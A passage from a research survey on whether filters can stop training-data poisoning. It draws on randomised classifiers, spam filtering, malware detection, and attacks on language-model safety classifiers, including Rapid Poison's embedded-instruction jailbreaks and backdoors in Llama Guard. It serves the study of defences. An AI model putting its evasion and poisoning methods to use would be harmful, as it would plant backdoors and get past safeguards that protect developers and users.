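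The 95% figure may be too pessimistic. The model assumes that the two classifiers disagree about carefully designed items no more often than about ordinary ones, but experiments suggest otherwise. The images that He and colleagues built to fool one detector fooled some other detectors nearly every time and others only rarely. The model also assumes that an item built to fool either classifier is equally likely to fool the other. This isn't true in the uneven example above, which is why the best odds there were 42 to 58.

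Indiscriminate attacks affect many inputs, which the attacker doesn't pick to suit a classifier. Against these attacks, the defender usually does best by always using the more accurate classifier. Tarpits and Poison Fountain seem closer to this case, while a poisoner who tests drafts is closer to a targeted attack.

The team also tested randomisation on Enron's emails. They trained two spam classifiers on separate sets of features, switched between them at random, and had an attacker try to learn the classification rule from their decisions. Switching made the rule harder to learn, but the advantage faded as the classifiers trained on more emails, probably because they became more alike. The same might happen to two quality classifiers trained on hundreds of thousands of the same documents.

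### Secret features in image forensics

*Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (Chen, Tondi and colleagues, 2018) reports the most encouraging results. Its detectors judged whether someone had adjusted an image's contrast or smoothed it. With all 686 features, the detectors made no mistakes on ordinary test images, but an attacker with knowledge of the detectors fooled them every time.

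The team then trained detectors on secret random subsets of the features. The attacker knew everything except the subset, and altered the images to fool the full detector, which uses all the features. The table gives results for subsets of 20 features, averaged over 100 random choices. Each range covers the different distances the attacker pushed the images past the full detector's boundary.

| Manipulation | Missed without attack | Missed under attack |
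|---|---|---|
| Adjusted contrast | 1.3% | 36–55% |
| Smoothing | 0% | 29–59% |

The attack spreads its changes over all 686 features. A detector that uses only 20 of them measures a small part of the change, and that part often points in the wrong direction.

Chen and colleagues suggest that these odds may deter an attacker who can't risk failure, but a poisoner can tolerate many failures. If poison passed a filter at these rates and the developer drew new features for each document, a poisoner would need to submit between about 420 and 860 documents to get 250 through.

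The attacker in these tests also did not account for the random choice. In a further experiment, the attacker trained 50 or 100 detectors on random subsets and attacked their average prediction. This worked about as well as attacking the full detector, and better with 100 detectors than with 50, so a larger number might have done more damage. The attacker could not query the real detector in any of the tests.

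### Repeated probing

An attacker who can query a randomised classifier can cancel out much of the randomness by repeating each query. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) showed this on five datasets, including one of phishing websites and one of mouse movements by people and bots. The defender combined 50 classifiers and answered at random in proportion to their votes, so if 80% of them classified an item as legitimate, the defender accepted it 80% of the time.

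The random answers lowered the attack rate by an average of 22.9%. The attacker then submitted every test item five times and trusted only the items that the defender accepted every time. An item with a 50% chance of acceptance is accepted all five times in 3% of cases, compared with 77% for an item with a 95% chance. Repeating the submissions raised the attack rate again by 16.7%, recovering most of what the attacker had lost.

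Someone who posts on the web can't probe a pretraining filter by submitting the same text repeatedly, but a customer of a fine-tuning service might be able to. If the service used a secret key and the exact text to choose the filter, identical uploads would get the same result, and repeating them would reveal nothing. The customer could then change a word in each upload to get a new random choice.

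### Randomised pairs that failed a better test

Random choice can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because attacks designed for a fixed target may fail for the wrong reason. Earlier researchers had reported that drawing one of two image classifiers at random for each image gave much better protection than a single classifier trained to resist attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, repeated the test with an attack designed for random pairs. These are typical results on CIFAR-10:

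| Defence and attack | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Single resistant classifier, standard attack | 45.7% |
| Random pair, older attack | 61.1% |
| Random pair, attack designed for it | 40.7% |

The older attack altered each image in a direction that averaged the two classifiers' weaknesses. This may fool neither classifier, even when a different alteration would have fooled at least one. The new attack works through the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the pair's average accuracy. Under this attack, the random pair did worse than the single classifier on all four datasets and with all five network designs, and the best policy was to use the resistant classifier every time.

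Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three classifiers trained to have different weaknesses. Each withstood about 87% of the attacks designed for the others, so an equal draw would be right about 58% of the time (two-thirds of 87%) against attacks designed for only one classifier. The older attack left accuracy at 43.4%, and the new one reduced it to 14.9%. A single alteration could still fool several classifiers when the attacker looked for one. Low transfer between two text filters would be similarly weak evidence that no style passes both.

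### Random noise during training

Some defences randomise the training itself. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, add two kinds of noise to every training image: a fixed pattern chosen to leave the model's predictions nearly unchanged, and random noise that changes at every training step. They state that adaptive attacks cannot break the defence because an attacker would have to prepare for far too many combinations of noise.

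They tested the claim with one backdoor attack, Sleeper Agent, on 24 poisoned datasets.

| What the attacker prepared for | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 83.5% | 21.5% |
| Random noise | 80.3% | 31.1% |
| Both kinds of noise | 79.1% | 30.5% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the adapted attacks fail, since the differences are within the stated error of 8 to 9 points. But the attacker's success rate rose by 9 to 10 points, nearly half of its original value, and 24 datasets are too few to rule out a real improvement. The argument about combinations is also weak. An attacker only needs poison that works on average over a sample of noise patterns, not poison prepared for every one. Sleeper Agent had already used this approach to cope with random cropping and flipping of images. The defence still blocked most of the attacks, but the evidence doesn't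 support calling it unbreakable.

### Keyed tests for poison

A test for poison can also use a secret key, but in recent work the key often belongs to the poisoner rather than the defender. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes poison that carries a hidden mark. People with the matching key can detect the poison reliably, while detection with a random key is no better than guessing (an AUROC near 0.5, where 1 is perfect). Whoever marks the poison has the key, so the method suits people who want to disclose their poison to chosen users. A hostile poisoner would leave out the mark or keep the key secret.

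*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that poisoners who only supply labelled training examples can't use keys of their own to hide a backdoor from a developer who examines the finished model. Either the key is part of the input that triggers the backdoor, where the developer can read it, or it affects the model only through the labels, and the developer can learn from those as the model did. A key could stay hidden if someone wrote it directly into the model's parameters, but a web poisoner can't do that.

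Nobody appears to have tested a keyed or randomly drawn filter on a language model's training data. The experiments above used small tasks such as classifying images and emails, and most of them concerned attacks on classifiers that were already trained. A first test would need little computing power. Researchers could rewrite existing poison until it passed both the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, then train small models on it to see how much of the poison's effect remained. If most of the effect remained, choosing randomly between those two filters would give a developer almost no protection.

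## What spam filtering shows

Email providers have been filtering spam for more than twenty years. Spammers have found ways past many kinds of filter, yet most inboxes remain usable, partly because of features of email, many of which don't carry over to training data.

### Scoring an email word by word

In 2002, the programmer Paul Graham described a simple statistical filter that many others went on to imitate. As Graham (2002) explains in *A Plan for Spam*, the filter counted how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones. It counted legitimate occurrences twice, to reduce the risk of blocking real mail. A word that occurred 400 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail would therefore have a spam probability of

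400 / (400 + 2 × 10) ≈ 0.95.

To score a new message, the filter took the 15 words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5 and combined them:

P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)).

The formula is easier to follow as odds. A probability of 0.95 means odds of about 20 to 1 that the message is spam, and the formula multiplies the words' odds together. Suppose a message has only three informative words, with odds of 20 to 1, 10 to 1 and 1 to 5. The combined odds are 40 to 1, or 98%, which is above Graham's cutoff of 90%. If the sender adds two words typical of legitimate mail, with odds of 1 to 20 each, the combined odds fall to 1 to 10, or 9%, and the message passes with its sales pitch unchanged.

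One of Graham's real examples was just as fragile. It scored 90.27%, with "madam", "promotion" and "republic" each having a spam probability of 0.99. "Perl", the name of a programming language, had a spam probability of 0.01 in Graham's mail. Had the sender included it, it would have replaced the weakest of the 15 words and lowered the score to 2%.

The sender could not have known this, because Graham's filter had learned from his own mail. Graham compared words like "Lisp", another programming language, to a password. One spam did get through because it happened to mention several programming languages and a friend's surname, but most other people's filters would probably have caught it. Graham wanted every user to have a separate filter, partly to make it hard for spammers to tune a message. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal with similar reasoning,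 that the filter should ignore common words because an attacker can guess that the recipient uses them.

The personal vocabulary a spam filter learns from one reader's mail is closer to one of Kerckhoffs's secret keys than anything in a public quality classifier is. A pretraining filter can't use personal vocabularies, because it selects pages for one model rather than for millions of separate readers.

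Graham also considered spammers who knew exactly how his filter worked. He expected that they would have to drop most of their sales pitch, and that the response rate, at best 15 per million recipients, would fall until spam was no longer profitable. The argument that evasion weakens an attack is more convincing for spam, which has to persuade human readers, than for poison, since a bland sentence that wouldn't sell anything can still teach a model a false claim.

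### How many good words it takes

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many innocent words a spammer would need to add to get a message past a filter. They attacked the naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters from their work on reconstructing secret filters. Naive Bayes uses word counts to set each word's weight separately, while maximum entropy fits all the weights together. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

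| How the spammer finds words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public word lists, no queries | 112 words | 149 words |
| Queries, keeping the first good words found | 59 words (3,083 queries) | 20 words (4,262 queries) |
| Queries, searching for the best words | 29 words (61,982 queries) | 9 words (68,987 queries) |

The spammer who could not query the filter looked for words that were much more common in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. Querying the filter with test emails helped a great deal. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test emails reasonable for a spammer trying to get 10 million messages through, but not for one trying to reach 1,000 accounts.

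The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but an attacker who could test messages against it could beat it much more easily, because it gave some words more weight. A developer who compared the two filters only on ordinary mail would have chosen the one more vulnerable to this attack.

Newer classifiers can have the same weakness. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tested two small neural language models, GPT-2 and BERT, that classified about 99% of Enron's emails correctly. The researchers found 11 "magic words" that could make the models miss spam, in the worst case all of it. The words had less effect when they appeared later in a message, whereas position makes no difference to a filter that only counts words.

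Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They disguised the spam among 5,000 recent messages and added these messages to the training data, counting each one up to 100 times. Before retraining, the query-based attacks had cut the amount of spam that the naive Bayes filter blocked by 63% or 87%, depending on the word list, and had got nearly all the spam past the maximum entropy filter. Afterwards, both filters blocked disguised spam about as well as they had originally blocked undisguised spam. However, the experiment showed only recovery from a known attack, because the spammers in it did not look for new words after the filters changed. Lowd and Meek could only hope that providers would retrain faster than spammers could adapt.

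### A filter that expects the disguise

A filter might also be designed to catch disguises it has not yet encountered. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an opponent who responds to it, apparently the first formal treatment of this kind. In the simplest version, a spammer gains 20 points for each spam that gets through and loses 1 point for each added word. The filter gains 1 point for a correct decision, loses 1 for missing spam, and loses at least 10 for blocking a legitimate message.

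The spammer responds to an ordinary naive Bayes filter by adding the fewest words that will get each message through. The filter then works backwards. For every message x′ that arrives, it estimates how likely the spammer is to have sent it:

P′(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would turn into x′.

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. The spammer wants to add as few words as possible, so they stop as soon as a message passes the filter. Removing any one of the added words would therefore make the filter classify the message as spam again, and the filter can check messages for this property.

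Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of which were spam.

| What the spammer did | Missed by ordinary filter | Missed by filter that expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when the spammer changed nothing, so adjusting it to account for added words restored its original performance. The adjusted filter also blocked none of the 2,412 legitimate messages.

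The result assumes that the filter knows the spammer's costs, and that the spammer plays perfectly while believing that the filter hasn't changed. Lowd and Meek call this unrealistic. A spammer who added a few more words than necessary would leave messages farther from the boundary. A poisoner unsure of a threshold has a reason to leave a similar margin.

When Dalvi and colleagues let spammers and the filter keep responding to each other, the game never settled. Words that spammers overused no longer made an email look legitimate, so the spammers dropped them. The words then began to look legitimate again, and the spammers went back to them. Similarly, a developer who retrained a poison detector only on the latest poison could make it miss older kinds again.

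### Poisoning the filter itself

In the 2004 game, spammers also could not tamper with the filter's training data. But a filter that learns from incoming mail learns partly from what spammers send. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used this to attack SpamBayes, a free filter that had more than 700,000 downloads.

Their attacker sends emails full of ordinary words. The recipient correctly labels them as spam, and the filter learns that ordinary words are a sign of spam. Before some smoothing, SpamBayes scores a word as

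s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam that contains the word and h is the share of legitimate mail that does. Suppose the training data has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears in 10 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, a strong sign of legitimate mail. If 101 attack emails all contain the word, it appears in 111 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.52. The word no longer counts in a message's favour.

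The attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages. The attacker's share of the text was much larger than 1%, because each attack email contained about 90,000 different words. At 2% of messages, the attack emails held 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A simple length limit would have caught them, although Nelson and colleagues point out that an attacker could adjust to such a limit.

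In a more selective version of the attack, the attacker tried to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent 300 emails to an inbox with 5,000 messages. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed its classification in 60% of cases.

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the suspicious email, and compares the two versions on 50 other messages. It repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the email if adding it clearly made the filter worse. In a preliminary test, RONI caught every email from the broad attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not catch the selective attack, because the damage showed only on a future message that was not among the 50.

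A backdoor in a language model would cause the same difficulty, since ordinary tests don't contain the trigger. RONI would also take far too much compute for web data, because it trains ten tiny filters to judge one email, and a pretraining dataset has billions of documents. Adding any single document would also hardly change a language model's test results.

### Safety classifiers that learn from attacks

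Some AI developers now update their safety classifiers much as spam filters are updated. When a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) slips past the classifier, a language model writes variations of it, and the developer trains the classifier on them. This method is called Rapid Response. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked it in *Rapid Poison*, and they say Anthropic uses it in its safeguards.

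The attacker submits working jailbreaks that also contain instructions aimed at the model that writes variations of them. These instructions make the model produce training examples of the attacker's choosing. Since each jailbreak led to about three examples, 18 poisoned jailbreaks were enough to control up to 1% of a training set of 6,000 examples.

At that rate, the attack could make Llama Guard 4, a public safety classifier, reject 98% of harmless questions about professional law, while affecting most other subjects much less. A different version created a backdoor that made the classifier miss up to 96% of harmful requests that mentioned a chosen topic. For another topic, the poisoned classifier missed 87% of harmful requests, compared with 6% for an unpoisoned one.

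Huang and colleagues' backdoor goes further than Nelson and colleagues' attack on SpamBayes, which used messages labelled as spam to make the filter block legitimate mail. The backdoor taught a classifier to accept harmful requests, even though the attacker could again supply only examples with one label, in this case unsafe.

The defences had mixed results. A language model that screened the jailbreaks missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Replacing the model that wrote the variations with one trained to ignore embedded instructions reduced false alarms on law questions from 98% to 0%. This is encouraging, but the attacker used fixed, handwritten instructions, and Huang and colleagues expect an adaptive attack to do better. They also created the backdoor by adding poison directly to the training set, which protecting the model that writes the variations would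 not prevent.

Both this method and Lowd and Meek's retraining give extra weight to a small number of recent attacks. That helps a filter adapt quickly, but it also multiplies the influence of anyone who plants a false example among them. The public DCLM classifier avoids this risk because its developers trained it once. If a developer kept retraining a filter on the poison it caught, attackers could also poison the filter itself by planting pages meant to be caught, for example to make it reject honest pages about a rival company.

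### Public rules and a closed service

SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, is the closest email equivalent of a public training-data filter. Its *Scores* page lists the files where anyone can look up how many points it gives for each test. By default, it treats a message with 5 points or more as spam, according to Unspam's *SpamAssassin Score Explained*. A spammer can install the program and test drafts in private, as a poisoner can with FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

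The spammer's private copy may still classify a message differently from the recipient's, because the result depends partly on information the spammer doesn't have. Administrators can change the scores and the threshold, and the Bayesian part learns from local mail. SpamAssassin also uses blocklists and shared databases of known spam, which a spammer can't get around by rewording alone. SpamAssassin's *The #1 Enterprise Open-Source Spam Filter* argues that using many kinds of test makes it harder for spammers to find one feature to work around.

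Google keeps more of Gmail's filter secret. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) explains that sorting the spam folder by score would help users find legitimate mail, but would also help spammers who regularly test whether their messages arrive. Google does disclose the kinds of evidence it uses. *Understanding Gmail’s spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists the sender's internet address and domain, whether the sender is authenticated, and feedback from users. Companies that send bulk mail can also check how Gmail rates their domain, which helps honest senders without telling spammers which words to use.

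According to Kumaran, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and Google still gives that figure in 2026. Kumaran doesn't explain how Google counts the spam it misses. Readers also can't tell from the figure how much secrecy helps, because Gmail has far more user reports and information about senders than a typical SpamAssassin installation.

Even that performance might not be enough against poison. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. If that is 99.9% of the total, about 10,000 a minute still get through. Spread over more than 2.5 billion users, they are a minor nuisance. But all the poison that gets past a training-data filter goes into the same model. A filter with 99.9% recall would let through 250 of 250,000 poisoned documents, enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor.

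### Spam written by language models

Language models could have upset this balance by making spam easier to rewrite. Researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere estimate that language models wrote at least 51% of the spam in their dataset by April 2025, along with 14% of emails that impersonated colleagues or business partners to commit fraud. Spammers used the models to polish their text and produce many versions of the same message. The dataset, which came from the security company Barracuda, contains emails already identified as unwanted or malicious, so researchers can't use it to tell whether machine-written spam gets past filters more often.

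Google also changed its filters in 2024, when it introduced a language model trained on spam, phishing and malware. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reports that with this model Google blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports a day. Wen also expected a second wave of attacks that season as scammers adjusted.

Better targeting seems to matter more than better writing. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, an experiment with 7,700 participants, emails personalised by a language model got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. It made no difference whether a person or a model had written the generic emails. The study measured how people reacted, not whether the emails would pass a filter. Spammers are also working on getting past filters. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots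 to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a phishing kit that tests messages against spam filters and rewrites any that fail.

### What email has that a training corpus lacks

Gmail's filters depend heavily on people who recognise spam and report it. Taylor and colleagues warn that if fewer than half of recipients report a new campaign, most of it could be labelled as legitimate in the filter's training data. A model's training corpus has no comparable readers, because users see the model's answers but not the documents behind them. Users may also never enter the trigger that reveals a backdoor.

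The comparison is more mixed on speed. According to Taylor and colleagues, a phishing campaign can change hourly. An email provider can respond while the campaign is still running, but a developer may not discover poison until long after training. However, an email filter has to decide almost at once, while a developer can hold a crawl for months, compare all its pages and apply a better filter before training. The extra time helps only if the developer learns about the new kind of poison in time.

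Sender reputation partly carries over to training data. Gmail tracks how much spam comes from each address and domain, and immediately treats messages from the worst sources as spam. Developers can similarly block websites, as the TildeOpen developers did with the Pravda network. But spammers responded to reputation checks by opening thousands of accounts with respected email services, and a poisoner who comments on a respected website benefits from its reputation in the same way. Establishing a source's reputation also requires someone to recognise bad content from it, so the shortage of labels limits this method too.

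False positives matter much more in spam filtering than in training-data filtering. Blocking a legitimate email can be serious, so Dalvi and colleagues weighted that error 10 to 1,000 times as heavily as missing a spam. Losing a good web page hardly matters, and the DCLM classifier discards 90% of the pages it scores. A developer filtering training data can therefore tolerate a much higher false positive rate than Google can, as long as the filter doesn't remove nearly everything on some subject.

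Missed poison is much harder to correct than missed spam. An email user can delete a spam message and report it, which may help to stop the next one. Deleting a poisoned document after training doesn't undo its effect on the model's parameters. Further training on clean data may weaken that effect, as it did with the brand preferences Graf and colleagues studied, but some of the backdoors Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested survived it. To be sure of removing the effect, a developer would have to find the poison and retrain the model without it, starting from a point before the poison was first used in training.

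## What malware detection shows

Google runs Gmail's filter on its own servers, so a spammer can only test it by sending email. Antivirus software usually runs on the customer's computer. Anyone who buys a copy can scan a file, change it and scan it again until the software accepts it, even if the vendor keeps its detection rules secret.

### Testing malware in private

An attacker can also keep the vendor from noticing the tests. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) installed 14 Android antivirus products on emulated phones and disconnected the server from the internet so that no file could reach the vendors. Real-time protection still worked in nine of them. These nine were imperfect stand-ins for the dozens of antivirus scanners that the VirusTotal service runs, because they detected less malware.

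Testing on VirusTotal takes less effort but is risky for a malware author. VirusTotal stores every file it receives, according to heise's *Operation Endgame*, and legitimate scanning services share data about uploads with antivirus companies. Malware authors who test new malware there may therefore be giving those companies a sample.

Some criminal services therefore sell the same kind of scan confidentially. One of them, Scan4you, operated from at least 2009 until 2016 and had thousands of users, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. It let customers upload files anonymously and promised not to tell the antivirus industry about them. The developer of Citadel, malware that infected more than 11 million computers, built Scan4you's scans into a toolkit so that its users didn't have to visit the website.

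AVCheck later served the same market and was one of the largest such services in the world, according to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*. Dutch, US and Finnish authorities shut it down in May 2025, and the Dutch police also set up a fake login page to confront and warn its users. *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas) reports that the authorities seized four domains and a server on 27 May, after undercover purchases. Court documents allege links to known ransomware groups. CyberScoop (2025) identifies AVCheck as one of the seized sites, along with two that disguised malware for customers. In January 2026, Dutch police arrested a 33-year-old man on suspicion of running AVCheck, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026).

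Closing such a service makes testing less convenient, but it doesn't remove the opportunity, because the antivirus products themselves are still for sale.

### One change that worked on most malware

In 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, studied the engine and model of CylancePROTECT, a closed product that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. They found that it strongly favoured files resembling a particular video game. When they added selected text strings from the game to a piece of malware, without otherwise changing it, the product usually accepted it.

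According to SC Media, the bias came from an exception that Cylance's programmers had made for the game, perhaps to prevent false alarms. Such exceptions can weaken training-data filters too. Nvidia's pipeline, for example, exempts high-scoring pages from its cruder rules.

The same list of strings worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to the researchers' blog, quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. Cylance disputed that the bypass was "universal" and put the success rate at 50% in its own tests. Even at that rate, an attacker would need very little effort to find malware that passed.

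Cylance released a patch on 21 July 2019, three days after the researchers published. The company added checks for tampering, retrained the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings and make similar ones harder to find. But it judged that attackers could almost certainly still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features, and that the researchers' method would probably work on other products that rely on machine learning. It advised vendors to keep using signatures and rules alongside their models.

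### When antivirus verdicts become labels

More recent research examines the use of antivirus engines to label training data. Developers of malware detectors need many programs labelled malicious or harmless. Checking each one by hand would take too long, so they often use the verdicts of antivirus engines, collected through services such as VirusTotal. The engines then act much like a training-data filter, except that they sort files into two classes instead of keeping or discarding them. If an engine mislabels a file, the new detector learns the mistake.

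Lan and colleagues used this to make detectors reject harmless Android apps. They hid a tiny file that antivirus engines recognise as malicious in a part of the app that common learned detectors don't examine, and the app still worked normally. They uploaded 160 such apps to VirusTotal, where an average of 13 of the 62 engines flagged each one. When they repackaged 20,284 apps without the malicious file, no engine flagged any of them, so the repackaging wasn't the cause.

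To avoid contaminating public data, the team simulated the rest of the attack by adding altered copies of TikTok's features, labeled "malware", to the training data. Five copies, or 0.015% of the training set, could be enough to make a detector reject the real TikTok app.

This attack depends on a known gap in what the developer's detector examines. If the detector examined the part of the app where the file was hidden, the poison would look different from the real app and might affect the detector's training much less. The attack also can't get malware labelled harmless.

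### Short patterns and whole files

*Weaponizing Ground Truth*, a 2026 study of Windows programs, removes both limits. Its attack, Bi-Iocane, relies on a general difference between antivirus engines and learned detectors. Engines still depend heavily on signatures, short patterns found in known malware. Learned detectors usually summarise a whole file, for example by counting how often each byte value appears or mapping which parts of the program call one another.

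Let V(x) be the engines' verdict on a program x, and let φ(x) be the features that the learned detector calculates from it. The attacker needs an altered program x′ for which

V(x′) ≠ V(x), but φ(x′) ≈ φ(x).

The training data then contains features almost identical to the original program's, but with the wrong label. A detector trained on enough such examples misclassifies the original program without the attacker having to change it.

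For each engine, removing a signature from malware meant changing about nine bytes per million on average. A change that small would barely affect a detector that counts byte values. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which features the detector uses, as long as they summarise a large part of the file. The attacker does need the engines' verdicts, which the researchers got by running 13 real engines, including Microsoft Defender and Kaspersky. Probing took an average of two seconds per malware sample.

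They could change the verdict in both directions, though not equally well.

| Change in verdict | Engines on which it worked | Average success on those engines | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware to harmless | 13 of 13 | 91.0% | 82.8–99.3% |
| Harmless to malware | 10 of 13 | 86.0% | 53.5–nearly 100% |

Some engines are harder to trigger by adding a suspicious pattern to a harmless program, possibly because they require several patterns together or check where a pattern occurs.

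### Thirteen engines and eight detectors

The researchers then combined the 13 engines into a panel that labelled a program harmless only if every engine accepted it. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets, made altered versions that the panel mislabelled, and added many slightly different copies of each to the training data. The full dataset held about 241,000 programs, 70% of which were for training. The researchers trained eight detectors on the poisoned training data. Together the detectors used six kinds of features, and two of them treated programs as images.

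The table shows how often the detectors misclassified the original, unaltered targets.

| Poisoned copies per target | Share of training data per target | Share for all 60 targets | Success, Microsoft Defender's labels | Success, 13-engine panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 64.6% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
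| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 97.9% | 92.08% |

Replacing one engine with 13 lowered the attack's success by only about six percentage points at the highest rate. The poisoned detectors did almost as well as clean ones on ordinary programs. Their average F1 score never fell more than 0.15 points below 97.43%, so a developer who ran only the usual tests would probably notice nothing.

The headline figure of 92.08% is for a poisoning rate of 0.06%. That rate counts the poison for one target, but the detectors trained on poison for all 60, which made up 3.7% of their data. Poison for one target may have helped or hindered the attack on another. The researchers also tested two targets individually, the WannaCry ransomware and the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus product. With the panel's labels and the largest number of copies, all eight detectors misclassified both. That suggests the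 attack doesn't need the other targets' poison, though two programs are a small sample.

The figure also doesn't reflect how hard it is to get the wrong label, because the altered versions of all 60 targets already had one. For a randomly chosen piece of malware, an attacker would have to change all 13 verdicts. If success on each engine were independent, the chance of doing so would be about 28%, the product of the 13 rates. The real share could be higher if files that fool one engine tend to fool others, but it can't exceed 82.8%, the rate for the hardest engine. This may not matter to an attacker who can choose from many pieces of malware, but it might stop one who needs a particular program to pass.

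Surprisingly, the attack succeeded more often at protecting malware (96.7%), where it had to change every verdict, than at discrediting harmless programs (87.5%), where one bad verdict was enough. The researchers suggest that adding patterns for many engines at once made the harmless programs less like the originals. If so, an attacker who needs only one bad verdict could probably do better by adding fewer patterns.

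### What happened on VirusTotal

VirusTotal uses more than 70 engines, and the researchers could not reproduce it in their laboratory. They submitted the original and altered versions of 30 harmless and 30 malicious programs to the real service.

| Programs | Engines that flagged the original | Engines that flagged the altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 25.9 |
| Malicious | 52.4 | 29.4 |

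Developers who use VirusTotal's verdicts commonly count a program as malicious if about ten or more engines flag it. The altered harmless programs were well above that threshold, so the test confirmed that attackers can get harmless programs labelled as malware using the real service. The altered malware was also above the threshold and would have kept its correct label, so the test did not confirm that attackers can get malware labelled as harmless.

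The researchers estimate that covering about 70 engines would require altering about 0.063% of a file. This estimate is extrapolated from 13 engines and assumes that the attacker can probe the others equally well and that all the changes can coexist in one program.

The result for harmless programs also suggests that 70 engines are less independent than their number implies. The researchers had probed only 13, yet nearly 26 flagged the average altered program. At least about half of those detections must have come from engines they had not probed, presumably because different vendors' engines detect the same patterns.

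Even after an attacker gets a false label on VirusTotal, the attack works only if a developer collects the mislabelled files and trains on them. The experiment did not test that step. A developer who rescanned old files, removed near-copies or accepted samples only from trusted sources might never use the poison.

### Defences that expected odd-looking poison

The researchers tried six defences on the most heavily poisoned data. Five were filters, including spectral signatures and two that Koh and colleagues attacked in 2018, which test training loss and distance from a class average. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. That would have been enough to remove nearly all the poison, but the attack still succeeded between 82.14% and 86.7% of the time with the panel's labels. Filtering by training loss was the most effective.

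These filters mostly look for examples that are unusual for their class or that share an odd signal. Bi-Iocane's poison consists of valid programs with only small changes, and what is wrong with them is mainly their label. A hundred similar programs with the same wrong label can make one another look normal.

The sixth defence was Levine and Feizi's method, which splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. The attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time, but this is a weak test of voting. With only five models, even a unanimous vote guarantees safety against at most two poisoned files, and a hundred copies would put about twenty in each part.

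A more promising defence would exploit the attack's need for many versions of the same program. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* recommends that developers group very similar files and limit the number or weight of files used from each group. It also recommends recording where each file came from and, when engines disagree or a label suddenly changes, running the suspicious program in a sealed environment to observe its behaviour. The experiment included none of these measures. A limit of five copies per group would be too loose, judging by the attack's 56.3% success rate with five copies, and nobody has tested a limit of one.

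### What a poisoner of web text could copy

Private testing is the easiest part for poisoners to reproduce, at least against public filters. A closed pretraining filter is more like Gmail's, because the developer sells no copies that a poisoner or a criminal testing service could probe. Cylance gave customers copies of its secret model, so its case is poor evidence that a secret pretraining filter would soon fail.

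Fine-tuning services that accept or reject uploaded data fall between these cases. They could keep every upload, as VirusTotal does, so that the filter's developer could study an attacker's test files. A developer who has released a filter for download doesn't receive those files.

Getting text past a whole panel of quality filters may be harder than getting malware past a panel of antivirus engines. A change that removes one engine's signature from malware usually leaves the other engines' signatures in place, so an attacker can remove them one at a time. A change that helps text pass one quality filter may make it less likely to pass another, as happened with the tarpit pages. Bi-Iocane still gives developers a reason to doubt that text is safe when public filters agree on it, but it doesn't show how much effort it would take to get poisoned text past them.

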